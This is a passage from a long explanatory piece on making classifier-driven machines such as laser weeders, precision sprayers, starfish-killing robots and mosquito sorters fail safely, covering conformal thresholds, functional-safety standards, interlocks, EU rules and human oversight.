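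To refuse to classify an unfamiliar animal, such as a lamb, the machine needs a model of its training pictures so it can reject anything too different from them. Hendrickx and colleagues note that engineers can add such a filter to an existing classifier, and that keeping the filter separate makes it clear why the machine refused a case. However, the filter doesn't use any information about where the classifier tends to go wrong.

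### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold so that the error rate on new cases stays below a chosen limit on average, even if the classifier's scores are poor. Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, explain how to apply it to a spot sprayer. A laser's designer who wanted to fire at no more than 1 percent of crop plants could use the same procedure:

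1. Train the classifier, then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect 999 crop plants that played no part in the training, and have a person confirm that each is a crop plant.
3. Run the classifier on all of them and record the weed score it gives each one.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 990th.
5. Fire only at plants that score above the threshold.

If the next crop plant comes from the same population as the 999 in the sample, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 plants. It scores above the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. Ties can only lower the chance. For a sample of n plants and a limit of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest score.

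This argument doesn't assume that the scores are probabilities. A bad classifier gives many crop plants high weed scores, which raises the threshold. The crop is still as safe as the designer specified, but more weeds survive.

Melki and colleagues, three of whom work for the French company Exxact Robotics, tested the method with a standard image network and the company's own pictures of European crops and weeds. To protect farmers, they limited the share of weeds the sprayer could miss. They report that the method can guarantee spraying at least 90 percent of weeds. Up to a tenth could still escape, which may be too many where the weed is Palmer amaranth.

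The designer should calibrate each class separately. If nine plants in ten are crop, a classifier that labels every plant as crop misses every weed but is wrong only 10 percent of the time, so a 10 percent limit on overall errors would accept it.

A designer can set an error limit for each class, which gives two thresholds. For instance, fewer than 1 percent of crop plants might score above 0.93, and fewer than 10 percent of weeds below 0.35. A plant that scores 0.60 could plausibly be either, so the method returns both labels. Scores between the thresholds form a referral band like Chow's, except that the designer derives it from two error limits instead of three penalties.

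### What the guarantee leaves out

The 1 percent is an average over crop plants like those in the sample, so it doesn't guarantee the safety of any particular plant or field, and it no longer applies if new plants differ from the sample. Suppose a laser works in ten equally large fields, kills no lettuces in nine, and kills a tenth of the crop in the last because that field grows an unusual red variety. The average is still 1 percent. Melki and colleagues cite a proof that no conformal method can guarantee its error rate for every individual case while giving usefully short lists of labels.

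The average also covers all the samples the designer might have drawn. Some sets of 999 plants are easier than others, and a threshold set on an easy one will be too low. A single machine calibrated once has a little less than a 50 percent chance of having a true error rate above 1 percent. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter method by Tong and colleagues, which picks a higher position in the sorted list so that the error rate stays below the limit with high probability. With 999 lettuces, moving the threshold from the 990th score to the 995th gives about 97 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent.

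A limit on the share of crop plants hit also differs from a limit on the share of shots that go wrong. In a field with 10,000 lettuces and 500 weeds, a 1 percent limit on crop plants hit allows 100 dead lettuces. If the laser also hits every weed, it fires 600 times, and one shot in six kills a lettuce.

Stricter limits need larger samples. A new crop plant has a 1 in (n + 1) chance of getting a higher weed score than every plant in a sample of n, so the sample can't support a limit lower than that. A limit of 1 percent needs at least 99 labelled crop plants, one in a thousand needs 999, and one in a million needs 999,999. With the minimum sample, the threshold is the highest weed score of any crop plant in it, so one weed mislabelled as a lettuce could raise the threshold so far that the laser almost never fires.

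A company like Carbon Robotics, which already has far more than a million labelled images, may be able to collect images of a million lettuces for calibration. But the calibration plants have to stay out of the training set and represent the fields where the machine will work. For a cat trap, collecting a million images of bilbies is impractical.

### Limiting harm instead of counting errors

A scorched leaf is less serious than a dead lettuce, but the method so far counts each as one error. Conformal risk control lets the designer give every outcome a loss between 0 and 1, say 0.1 for the leaf and 1 for the lettuce, and limits the average loss. The standard version requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold moves. If L₁ to Lₙ are the losses that a given threshold would have caused on n past cases, the designer picks the lowest threshold for which

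(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the loss on the next case if it goes as badly as possible. Even if the threshold would have caused no harm in any past case, the left side is 1 / (n + 1), so a limit of one in a million again needs at least 999,999 cases.

*CORA* (2026) uses this formula for AI agents that operate phone apps, and lets an agent act alone only when a risk score is low enough. According to the paper, a limit of 0.01 means that on average no more than 1 percent of autonomous actions are harmful. The actual guarantee is somewhat weaker, because the average includes every action the agent proposes, even those the safeguard blocks. If the agent carries out only half of its proposals, up to 2 percent of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

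A grower may well care more about the share of shots that go wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers that share, but it can also raise it. If the highest-scoring plant in the field is an odd lettuce, a threshold just below its score makes every shot wrong. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that losses that behave this way are typical of object detection and that the standard guarantee can fail for them. It shows that the limit still holds approximately if the sample is large compared with the number of thresholds the designer tries. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops guarantees for a wider class of methods and applies them to selective image classification and to false discoveries in tumour images.

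A weeding machine also has to find the plants in an image before it can classify them or aim. A plant the detector misses never gets a score, so a limit on classification errors alone doesn't cover it. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) sets two parameters in sequence so that the guarantee covers both stages of detection.

*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* illustrates how much the averaging matters when a detector steers a moving machine. In this 2026 study, a robot uses its camera to follow another, and a safety filter changes its motor commands to allow for perception errors. When the researchers calibrated this allowance in easy positions, it was too small near the edge of the camera's view, and the robot broke its safety limits. Calibrating it in difficult positions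 made it so large that the filter often couldn't find a permissible command. Adjusting the allowance to the risk of each position avoided both problems.

A laser's designer could similarly set a separate threshold for each crop and growth stage. That would protect the red lettuces better, but every group would need its own sample. With a 1 percent limit for each group, ten groups need at least 990 labelled plants in total, compared with 99 for a single threshold.

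### What the machine does without a verdict

Even when the classifier abstains, the nozzle passing over the plant is either open or shut. The right default depends on how much harm would come from wrongly opening it or wrongly keeping it shut.

If the machine has a usable score but nobody is free to take the referral, it must again choose between acting and holding. The laser should fire above 0.91 and hold below it. If a camera fails and there is no score, the best remaining estimate of p is how common weeds are in the field, and the machine should act on everything if that frequency exceeds the same threshold. The sprayer on a tolerant crop should therefore spray everything if more than about one plant in six is a weed. The laser would need a field that was 91 percent weeds, and it couldn't aim without a picture anyway, so it should hold fire. On a *Wolbachia* mosquito line, where a wrong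 release does more harm than a wrong discard, the sensible default is to discard the insect.

John Deere's See & Spray Select lets the farmer choose whether its fallback mode shuts the boom off or sprays everything. According to Sprayers101, the mode starts when the boom leaves its permitted height of 66 to 120 centimetres, when the nozzles move too fast in a turn, or when a light or processor fault occurs. Spraying everything on bare ground before sowing wastes herbicide but harms no crop. In a crop that can't tolerate the herbicide, the same setting could destroy whatever the boom passes over, so the right choice can change when the farmer switches herbicides.

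These triggers are fixed rules about working conditions and don't depend on how confident the machine is about any one plant. Like a filter for novel cases, they stop the machine from relying on pictures taken in conditions it wasn't built for. A weed hidden under straw won't trigger them, because the height, speed and light are normal.

Some sprayers use a default between on and off. A competing system, WEEDit, can spray the whole field at a fraction of the full dose and add the full dose wherever it detects a weed. According to Sprayers101, the weak dose is enough for the smallest weeds, which a camera is most likely to miss. But a larger weed that the camera misses also gets only the weak dose, which adds to the risk of herbicide resistance.

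### "Undecided" in the rules for making medicines

European medicine regulators have proposed writing abstention into their manufacturing rules. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) and the European Commission consulted jointly in 2025 on the draft, *Annex 22* to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The annex would apply to trained models in critical uses, such as a classifier that accepts or rejects products on a production line, but only if they stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input.

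Clause 9.2 calls for a threshold that ensures the model classifies "only when suitable". If the confidence score is very low, the manufacturer should consider whether the model ought to flag the outcome as "undecided". This is weaker than a duty to abstain, and the draft gives no number for "very low". It also doesn't specify what should happen to an undecided item, so the manufacturer would have to choose the default state.

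Other clauses would make abstention easier to check. Where applicable, the system should log the confidence score for each prediction during testing, which would let an inspector draw the risk–coverage curve. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and the test data must include enough examples of every relevant subgroup. But the draft's examples of test measures, such as accuracy and sensitivity, don't include the share of undecided items. A manufacturer could therefore report high accuracy for a model that left most of the difficult items undecided.

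On November 4, 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* described the annex as still a consultation draft, which had drawn about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text. The main open question was whether to allow generative AI in critical uses, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency's notice for a workshop it held that summer. The draft rules it out, but some respondents wanted to permit it with safeguards.

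### When the machine refuses too often

Critics of abstention object that people will override or switch off a machine that keeps declining to work, and then lose its protection in the easy cases as well as the doubtful ones. Hendrickx and colleagues accept the general point that a highly accurate model that rarely makes a prediction is inadequate for practical use, as is one that always predicts and is often wrong.

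These machines work so fast that referring plants to people quickly becomes impractical. At 24 dollars an hour, a two-cent referral pays for three seconds of work, so one person can judge 20 pictures a minute. If a laser weeder assesses 10,000 plants a minute and refers 1 percent of them, it needs five people. With only one, it can refer no more than 0.2 percent, and it must either stop for each answer or return to the plant later. Chow's rule does not account for this limit because it assigns the same cost to every referral, however long the queue. When staff time is the limit, it makes more sense to fix the share of plants the machine may refer and have it refer those where a referral saves the most.

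Sprayer operators already work around fallback mode. Sprayers101 reports that they often drive one or two miles an hour slower so that the boom's swing in a turn doesn't trigger all the nozzles. It gives no figures, and slowing down does no harm beyond the lost time. But the habit suggests that drivers notice when a machine abstains and change how they work to prevent it. They might respond less helpfully if the way to prevent it were to disable a sensor.

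Improving the classifier is a better way to reduce refusals than loosening the threshold, which would cause more errors. In 2025 a John Deere manager told the *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* that the system "loses confidence" when the boom is about 47 inches or more above the ground, and then sprays everything by default. The company had since improved the model to work at greater heights, which the manager said would make it more useful late in the season.

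The manager gave no error rates for the new heights, and farmers would need them to judge whether the machine now detects weeds better or merely abstains less. John Deere also has a commercial reason to reduce abstention. Under the payment plan that charges for each unsprayed acre, the company earns nothing from ground the machine sprays in fallback mode.

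## Limiting the damage by means outside the classifier

Functional-safety engineers design the parts of a machine that protect people when something else fails. They design the machine around the classifier so that its errors can't cause serious harm. Calibration and thresholds matter less to them, because even with perfect calibration, one in a thousand cases scored 0.999 is wrong. If a weeding laser loses power whenever its hood lifts off the ground, it can't burn a bystander, even if the classifier mistakes the bystander's boot for a weed.

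### How reliable a safety function has to be

The switch that cuts the laser's power performs a safety function, a task that keeps the machine in a safe state or returns it to one. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades such functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, from safety integrity level 1 to 4. ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, uses performance levels a to e. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the two scales correspond roughly as follows.

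| Average running time between dangerous failures | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 hours | none | a |
| 100,000 to 330,000 hours | 1 | b |
| 330,000 to 1 million hours | 1 | c |
| 1 to 10 million hours | 2 | d |
| 10 to 100 million hours | 3 | e |
| 100 million to 1 billion hours | 4 | none |

Under ISO 13849, the designer chooses the performance level based on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. If a hazard can kill, workers face it every day and they can hardly avoid it, the designer must choose level e.

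No image classifier comes near these figures on its own. A laser weeder fires up to 600,000 times an hour. If any wrong shot could injure somebody, even the least strict end of level d would allow only one wrong shot in 600 billion.

The engineer therefore relies on a separate switch to cut the laser's power when somebody reaches under the hood. Suppose that somebody does this about once a year on each machine while the laser is running, and that the switch fails one time in a thousand. Even if the classifier mistook every hand for a weed, one machine would injure somebody about once in 1,000 years, and a fleet of 500 about once every two years.

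### Why a learned model fits the standards badly

The hours in the table describe parts that break at random, such as relays and sensors. Software doesn't wear out, but it makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, so the standards govern how people develop it. Engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to a piece of code and test that piece.

A learned model breaks this chain. Nobody can completely describe what a person at the edge of a field looks like, so thousands of pictures replace the written requirement. An inspector can't find the lines of code that determine how the model handles a crouching child, because that behavior is spread over millions of weights. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and advises against it from level 2 upward.

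ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing safety methods can handle it. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under current standards, Class II covers AI that needs additional methods, and Class III covers AI for which no adequate methods are known. A deep neural network that recognises people is very unlikely to qualify for Class I.

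The report also classifies AI by its role in the machine. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety function, as when a camera's classifier determines whether the machine brakes for a person. Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing the safety system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making the machine need its brakes more often. At level D, the AI is separated enough that it can't affect the safety function. A designer who puts a weed classifier at level D can use almost any model, because the safety argument depends on the separation.

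TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes options but contains no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the scheme into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples.

### What the law asks of safety components that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers. Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but an independent body must examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and such systems built into a machine, before they are sold. Self-evolving control systems must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, record data on safety decisions and allow people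 to correct the machine at any time.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the field clearly qualifies, but lawyers could argue either way about a model that the maker trains once and then freezes. The rule doesn't cover a crop-and-weed classifier that plays no part in protecting people, so the regulation will make a laser weeder safer for people nearby without reducing the risk that it kills lettuces.

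The EU's AI Act would have added its own duties for AI in machinery, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus removed machinery and its AI safety components from the act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems (Ståhl and Romani, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, 2026). The EU Council gave the amendment final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to write the AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead.

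Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record of why. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exempt such brakes. From January, the Machinery Regulation's rules on outside examination and record-keeping will address part of their concern, provided the brake counts as self-evolving.

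The main international standard for autonomous farm machines is ISO 18497. A 2024 revision split it into four parts, which cover general design principles, protection against obstacles, the zones in which a machine may work on its own, and verification methods. Like the law, the standard deals with people and obstacles around the machine and sets no limit on how much of the crop the machine may destroy.

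### Limits on dose, energy and reach

The most dependable limits are physical, because no software error can remove them. COTSbot's needle is too short to reach the reef from cruising height, so the robot can't inject anything until it descends. The Felixer's cartridge holds less poison than the dose that would kill half of all bilbies, so a bilby squirted once by mistake will probably survive. A second squirt soon afterwards would take the bilby past that dose, so the limit works only if the trap doesn't fire at the same animal again in that time.

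A designer can also limit the total damage by capping how often the machine fires. Suppose a laser weeder passes 40 lettuces and ten weeds in each metre of bed. It normally fires about 100 times in ten metres, so the designer adds a simple counter that stops the machine after 200 shots in any ten metres. If a faulty update then makes the classifier label every plant a weed, the machine stops after four metres. By then it has killed 160 lettuces, worth 80 dollars at 50 cents each.

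The counter limits the damage from many confident errors at once, which a higher threshold does little to prevent, but not from a small, steady error rate. If the laser kills one lettuce in 40, it fires 110 times in ten metres and never reaches the limit, but it destroys 2.5 percent of the crop.

Limiting a machine's energy also protects people. When someone has to work within reach of an industrial robot, the usual rule limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second and lets it move only while the worker holds down an enabling switch. A slow arm can still hit the worker, but the worker has more time to get away.

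### Stopping when a person is near

A presence sensor, such as a laser scanner or a light curtain, stops the machine when anything enters a protected area. It doesn't need to identify what it has detected. It does need to detect a person early enough, and the necessary distance follows from the speeds. If the machine travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at a rate a, while a person walks toward it at speed u, the two close a distance of

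v × t + v² / (2a) + u × (t + v/a)

before the machine stands still. For a robot that moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, with a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, this comes to 3.4 metres. At 4 metres a second, a more typical speed for a large sprayer, it comes to 17.2 metres.

Such a sensor works well on a factory floor, where nothing else should be moving nearby. In a field, tall crops and blowing leaves also enter the protected area, and the machine would stop too often to be practical. Manufacturers can avoid these stops by using a camera with a learned person detector, but the classifier then becomes part of the safety function, with all the difficulties that TR 5469 describes.

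In November 2023, a robot in South Korea fatally injured a man who was working within its reach while it still had power. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets at a vegetable sorting centre in South Gyeongsang province. The man, a robotics company employee in his forties, was checking its sensor before a trial run that the company had already postponed because of a problem with that sensor. The arm grabbed him and pressed him against the conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest, and he died in hospital. Police said the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box, and they investigated whether the site's safety managers had been negligent.

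The police account doesn't establish that the robot used a learned classifier. A simple light beam that reacts to any object would explain the same mistake, so the case is weak evidence about machine learning. A gate switch that cut power to the arm as the man entered would have protected him regardless of how the sensor worked. But technicians often have to keep a machine powered to test it, and then they need other protection, such as the low speed limit and the enabling switch.

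### Vetoes and the rice tractor

An interlock can also be a fixed rule, or veto. In the early Felixers, a break in the upper light beam locked the trap, and the beam's reading didn't depend on identifying the animal. The sprayer's fallback mode likewise relies on separate measurements, such as boom height.

*Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (Merryman-Smith, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a university course project in Florida, proposes a tractor that sprays weeds in rice fields, with a veto that depends on the classifier's own output. The team regards a missed weed as recoverable and herbicide on rice as irreversible, so a hard-coded rule keeps the spray valve shut whenever the detector predicts rice, at any confidence. No later module can override this rule.

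The veto rule can protect only the rice that the detector recognises. The main detector learns to recognise rice rather than weeds, and the software treats everything outside a high-confidence rice box as a candidate weed zone. If the detector misses a young rice plant because it resembles a wild grass, it makes no rice prediction, so the veto doesn't apply. The same error leaves the plant outside any rice box, so the ground it stands on becomes a candidate for spraying.

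The veto does help protect rice that the software identifies with low confidence. A plant that scores 0.32 as rice is below the high-confidence level and falls in the weed zone, but the veto still spares it. The designers could have achieved the same result by lowering the score at which the software accepts a plant as rice, so the veto is effectively a threshold.

Other parts of the design conflict with its stated priority of protecting rice. A smaller version of the detector drops rice predictions below 0.25 but keeps weed predictions down to 0.15, so it accepts a weed label at lower confidence than a rice label. Its training also gives the weed class three times the weight of rice, to discourage missed weeds. Merryman-Smith and colleagues justify the two thresholds by the higher cost of spraying rice, but that would be a reason to set the weed threshold above the rice threshold.

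The final check before spraying also contradicts itself. As written, it requires a rice score above 0.5 and a predicted class other than rice. A detector whose only class is rice can't meet both conditions, so the valve would never open, which can't be what the designers intended.

A correct label may not protect the whole plant if the box is in the wrong place. On a second set of rice pictures, only 0.4 percent of 6,000 predicted boxes matched a marked plant under the usual overlap test, and 5.6 percent under a looser one. Merryman-Smith and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how annotators drew the boxes in the two sets. That may plausibly explain the low detection scores, but a nozzle may still spray whatever lies outside the box, so a veto needs accurate positions as well as accurate labels.

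The design does include one limit from another sensor. A lidar finds the crop rows, and the software restricts the camera picture to the strip between them. If the same mask also limited where the nozzles could fire, rice in the rows would be safe even when the detector missed it. The mask would also spare weeds in the rows, which the design wrongly treats as free of weeds. If the camera and lidar were misaligned by a few centimetres, the mask could expose some of the rice to the nozzles.

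Nobody has run the system on a real tractor or tested the veto on difficult cases, and the designers have set no limit on how often it may spray rice. Merryman-Smith and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and want such a limit set before any field trial. A better veto would use information that camera errors can't affect. For example, some field robots record where they sow each seed and later weed around those positions without having to recognise any plants.

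### Sorting mosquitoes in several stages

A factory can also put several imperfect checks in a row. *Efficient production of male Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* (Crawford, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) describes how Verily did this for releases in Fresno County, California. As in any *Wolbachia* programme, the serious error was releasing an infected female.

A mechanical sieve first holds back most female pupae, which are about 19 percent wider than males. Only 2.5 percent of the pupae that pass are female. The adults that emerge walk down a narrow path under a camera, where air jets and a shutter separate them. The machine rejects any group it can't separate. An industrial vision program then compares each picture with templates of male antennae and genitalia. The program uses a conventional matching method, a point that Duman-Scheel's description left open.

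Insects that pass wait in a release tube while a learned classifier scores their pictures. Verily trained this neural network on 2.1 million labelled images. Five non-experts then label each of the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest male scores and another 1 percent chosen at random. An expert checks any picture that they disagree on or call female. If the expert confirms a female, workers remove her section of the tube before it leaves the factory.

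The waiting period is as useful as the extra classifier because it separates the machine's decision from the irreversible step, giving the factory time for slower and better checks. A mosquito in a tube can still be discarded, whereas a sprayer's decision takes effect within milliseconds.

The line also rejects insects when the classification is uncertain, since that is the less harmful error. It still rejected about 4 percent of males after engineers improved the flow of insects under the camera.

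In 2018 the programme released 14.4 million males over 293 hectares. At the peak of the season, the treated areas had 95.5 percent fewer females than comparable untreated ones. Crawford and colleagues estimate that the whole line would release one female for every 900 million males, with a 95 percent confidence interval from one in 200 million to one in 26 billion. The estimate given in Duman-Scheel's review, one in 26 billion, is the most favourable end of that interval and about 29 times better than the central figure. The journal published a one-page amendment, Crawford and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2020), four months after the paper.

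### When the stages share a cause of error

Nobody counted 900 million males to find one female. Crawford and colleagues estimated how often each stage lets a female through and multiplied the rates, on the assumption that the stages fail independently. With round numbers of about the right size, suppose that one insect in 40 is female after the sieve, that the vision program passes one female in 500, and that the learned classifier and the reviewers together miss one in 45,000 of those. The product is

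1/40 × 1/500 × 1/45,000 = 1/900,000,000.

The multiplication is valid only if a female that fools the vision program is no more likely than any other to fool the later checks. This may not hold, because the later checks use pictures from the same camera. *Predictive Classification of Insects* (Desnoyer, Criswell and colleagues, 2020), a Verily patent application, describes both programs working from the same image. Its categories include intersex insects and gynandromorphs, which are part male and part female. A female with male-looking antennae could pass both programs for the same reason. The reviewers might miss her too, since they see only 2 percent of the pictures, and the learned classifier picks half of those.

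A picture can also be right about the wrong insect. Suppose a male walks under the camera and a female slips into the release tube behind him. Every later check would examine a good photograph of a male and correctly approve it. If this happened with one in 100,000 of the females that pass the sieve, the rate from this cause alone would be

1/40 × 1/100,000 = 1/4,000,000,

which is 225 times the independent estimate. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, but it shows how a rare shared cause can outweigh everything else. Making the learned classifier ten times better would improve the independent estimate to one in 9 billion and leave the rate of one in 4 million unchanged.

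Safety engineers have long faced the same problem with duplicate hardware. IEC 61508 suggests estimating β, the share of a device's failures that would also disable its duplicate at the same time. If two switches each fail on one occasion in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one occasion in a million. With a β of 5 percent, both will fail together on about 0.05 × 1/1,000, or one occasion in 20,000. Engineers reduce β by using different kinds of sensor, separate power supplies and different makers. The sieve on Verily's line provides this kind of diversity because it measures the insect's body without using a picture.

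The difference between these estimates matters more as releases grow. *Google wants to release 16 million sterile mozzies* (Beebe, 2026) reports that Google's Debug programme has asked for permission to release up to 32 million males in California and Florida. At a rate of one female in 900 million, the chance of releasing any females would be about 4 percent, while at one in 4 million the programme should expect to release eight.

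Eight females among 32 million males might still satisfy a regulator. Hawaii Unites' *EPA Disregards Risks and Rubber-Stamps Google’s Mosquitoes for Release in Hawai‘i*, a newsletter from opponents of a different release, quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency as allowing one female per 250,000 males, which would permit 128. But even a few fertile females can matter if the releases have nearly wiped out the wild population, because the females then have little competition.

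Field results so far are mixed. Crawford and colleagues found no infected larvae in the Fresno treatment areas, and Duman-Scheel reports no female contamination in Beebe's Australian trial, which released about three million males. But researchers in Singapore, who used the same sorting line in the Tampines housing estates, caught growing numbers of infected females from May 2020. They concluded that a few fertile females had probably got through the sorting, although they couldn't completely rule out survivors from an earlier phase with cruder sorting. At a rate of one in 900 million, the programme would have had to release hundreds of millions of males before a single female became likely.

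In the Yishun estates, the same researchers instead sorted pupae with glass plates, which left between one and three females in every thousand insects, and then gave all the insects a low dose of X-rays that sterilises females. The bacterium did not establish itself there during more than two years of releases. Cruder sorting followed by X-rays worked better because a female that looks male in a photograph still gets the same dose as any other. The irradiated males competed somewhat less well for mates. *Wolbachia-Aedes Mosquito Suppression Strategy*, from Singapore's National Environment Agency (NEA), now lists low-dose X-rays as an additional step after sorting because no sorting method is 100 percent accurate.

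### What an interlock can't recognise

X-rays work as a safeguard because they sterilise a female at a dose that leaves a male able to mate. Other outside measures depend on a physical difference between what the machine should act on and what it should spare. A person is much larger than a weed, so a scanner can protect people without having to identify plants. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans survive a spray that kills pigweed. A kangaroo is tall enough to break a light beam that a cat walks under, so the beam can be used to stop the machine from acting on kangaroos.

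There is no such difference between a lettuce seedling and a weed of the same size. Both are small, green and soft, and the same laser pulse kills either one. To tell them apart reliably, a device would have to analyse their shape or colour, which would make it another classifier with its own errors. Growers could create a difference artificially, and researchers at the University of California, Davis have marked crop plants with fluorescent material that a simple camera can detect. But someone then has to mark every crop plant, because the machine can't distinguish an unmarked lettuce from a weed.

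An interlock can protect crop plants by their recorded positions, without having to identify them, but it also protects the weeds nearby. Suppose a seeder records where it places each lettuce, 30 centimetres apart, and an interlock prevents the laser from firing within three centimetres of any of those points. The lettuces would be fairly safe even with a very poor classifier, as long as the map was accurate. However, the protected zones would cover six of every 30 centimetres along the row, so about a fifth of the weeds in the row would survive, including those closest to the lettuces. To kill them, the laser would have to fire inside the zones, where only the classifier could distinguish weeds from lettuces.

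## Keeping a person in the decision

An experienced grower can usually tell a lettuce seedling from a weed of the same size, which no interlock can do. Engineers who hold the fourth view therefore want a person to take part in any irreversible decision. How much that person helps depends on how long the machine can wait for an answer and how well people catch the mistakes of a machine that is usually right.

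### The case for a human decision

If a sprayer kills a neighbour's vines, the neighbour will want someone to explain what happened and pay for the damage. A person who has to approve the spraying has a reason to be careful, and an investigator can later ask what they saw. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that when an AI system does harm, it will matter how far its overseer followed the instructions, and that the overseer needs training and authority. Without them, accountability can turn into scapegoating. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) warns that the nearest operator may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

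People also know things the sensors can't register. A grower may know that this year's lettuce is a red variety, and a ranger may have heard that someone released bilbies nearby last week.

A person can also act as a second check, which is most useful if the person's errors differ from the classifier's. A reviewer who sees only the same blurred photograph as the classifier may well make the same mistake, like the later checks on the mosquito line.

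### Four ways to involve a person

Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves every action before the machine carries it out. Under a less demanding one, a person reviews only referred cases, such as plants in the referral band, and the machine handles the rest alone. A person can also supervise the machine as it works and press a stop button only if something goes wrong. Finally, a person can set limits beforehand, for example on the area, the crop or the threshold, and let the machine make each decision within them.

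If the person isn't paying attention, a machine that needs approval doesn't fire until someone approves, but a supervised machine keeps firing until someone stops it.

Referral works well for parcel-handling robots because a parcel can wait on the belt while a person looks at it. Plus One Robotics, which makes these robots, argues in *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* that a robot able to handle every odd package would cost too much to build, so the robot will sometimes need outside help. The company has an interest in that conclusion.

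Laser weeders rely more on limits set beforehand, and nobody checks the individual shots. The operator can adjust the weeding settings on a tablet and use photographs to define a "plant profile" for a field. One customer quoted in Carbon Robotics' *Carbon AI* uses eight profiles for 13 crops, and another uses them to target only the most troublesome weeds.

### How COTSbot moved from approval to autonomy

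The engineers who built COTSbot, the starfish-injecting robot, gave it more freedom in stages. In September 2015 they tested its mechanical parts and navigation in Moreton Bay, near Brisbane. QUT (2015) announced that in the next trial, on living starfish at the Great Barrier Reef, a person would verify every identification before the robot could inject. The team planned to have it working on its own by December.

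The robot spent much of the reef trials on a tether to a boat with WiFi, according to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2017). The researchers watched through its cameras, checked each starfish it identified and approved each injection. Once they were satisfied with its work, they let it inject without approval and only monitored it.

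When COTSbot's classifier has low confidence about whether something is a crown-of-thorns starfish, the robot photographs it for a person to check later. The answer comes too late for that encounter, but the developers can use it to improve the classifier. The team also expected divers to follow a few days behind the robot and kill the starfish it had left. A starfish left alone because of doubt would therefore eat coral for a few more days, which is acceptable if it avoids a wrong injection.

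Other limits remained after the team stopped approving injections. The robot searches a set area in straight lines, and its two litres of poison are enough for only 200 injections, according to ASME.

The approval stage was a useful test as well as a safeguard, because each refusal recorded a mistake that the robot would have made. But none of these accounts gives how many injections the researchers approved and refused, or the error rate they were willing to accept. One of the developers told Cosmos that the detection was "consistently reliable", which is hard to assess without those numbers. QUT now gives an accuracy of 99.4 percent. If the remaining 0.6 percent were all wrong injections, the robot would make about one per load of poison. But the 0.6 percent may also include missed starfish, in which case it would make fewer.

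### How much time each machine leaves

A person can approve every action only if the machine acts slowly enough and the target stays where it is. Carbon Robotics' *LaserWeeder G2 400* describes a 16-laser machine that shoots up to 6,667 weeds a minute. That leaves

60,000 milliseconds / 6,667 = 9 milliseconds

per weed. The lasers work in parallel, so each has about 144 milliseconds to deal with a weed. A blink takes 100 to 150, according to Flammini (2025), in *Two new products from Carbon Robotics*. At three seconds a picture, the grower would have to employ 333 people to approve every shot.

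These people would also have to answer quickly. The machine is 4.57 metres wide and covers up to 0.65 hectares an hour, so at that rate it advances at least 40 centimetres a second. It is 2.16 metres long, so a plant is beneath it for at most about five and a half seconds. If the answer took longer, the machine could not act on it until the next pass.

A supervisor can stop the laser weeder but can't prevent individual wrong shots. If the supervisor takes two seconds to notice a fault and press the button, the machine can fire 222 more times. If they inspect the bed only every ten minutes, it can fire more than 66,000 times before they discover the problem.

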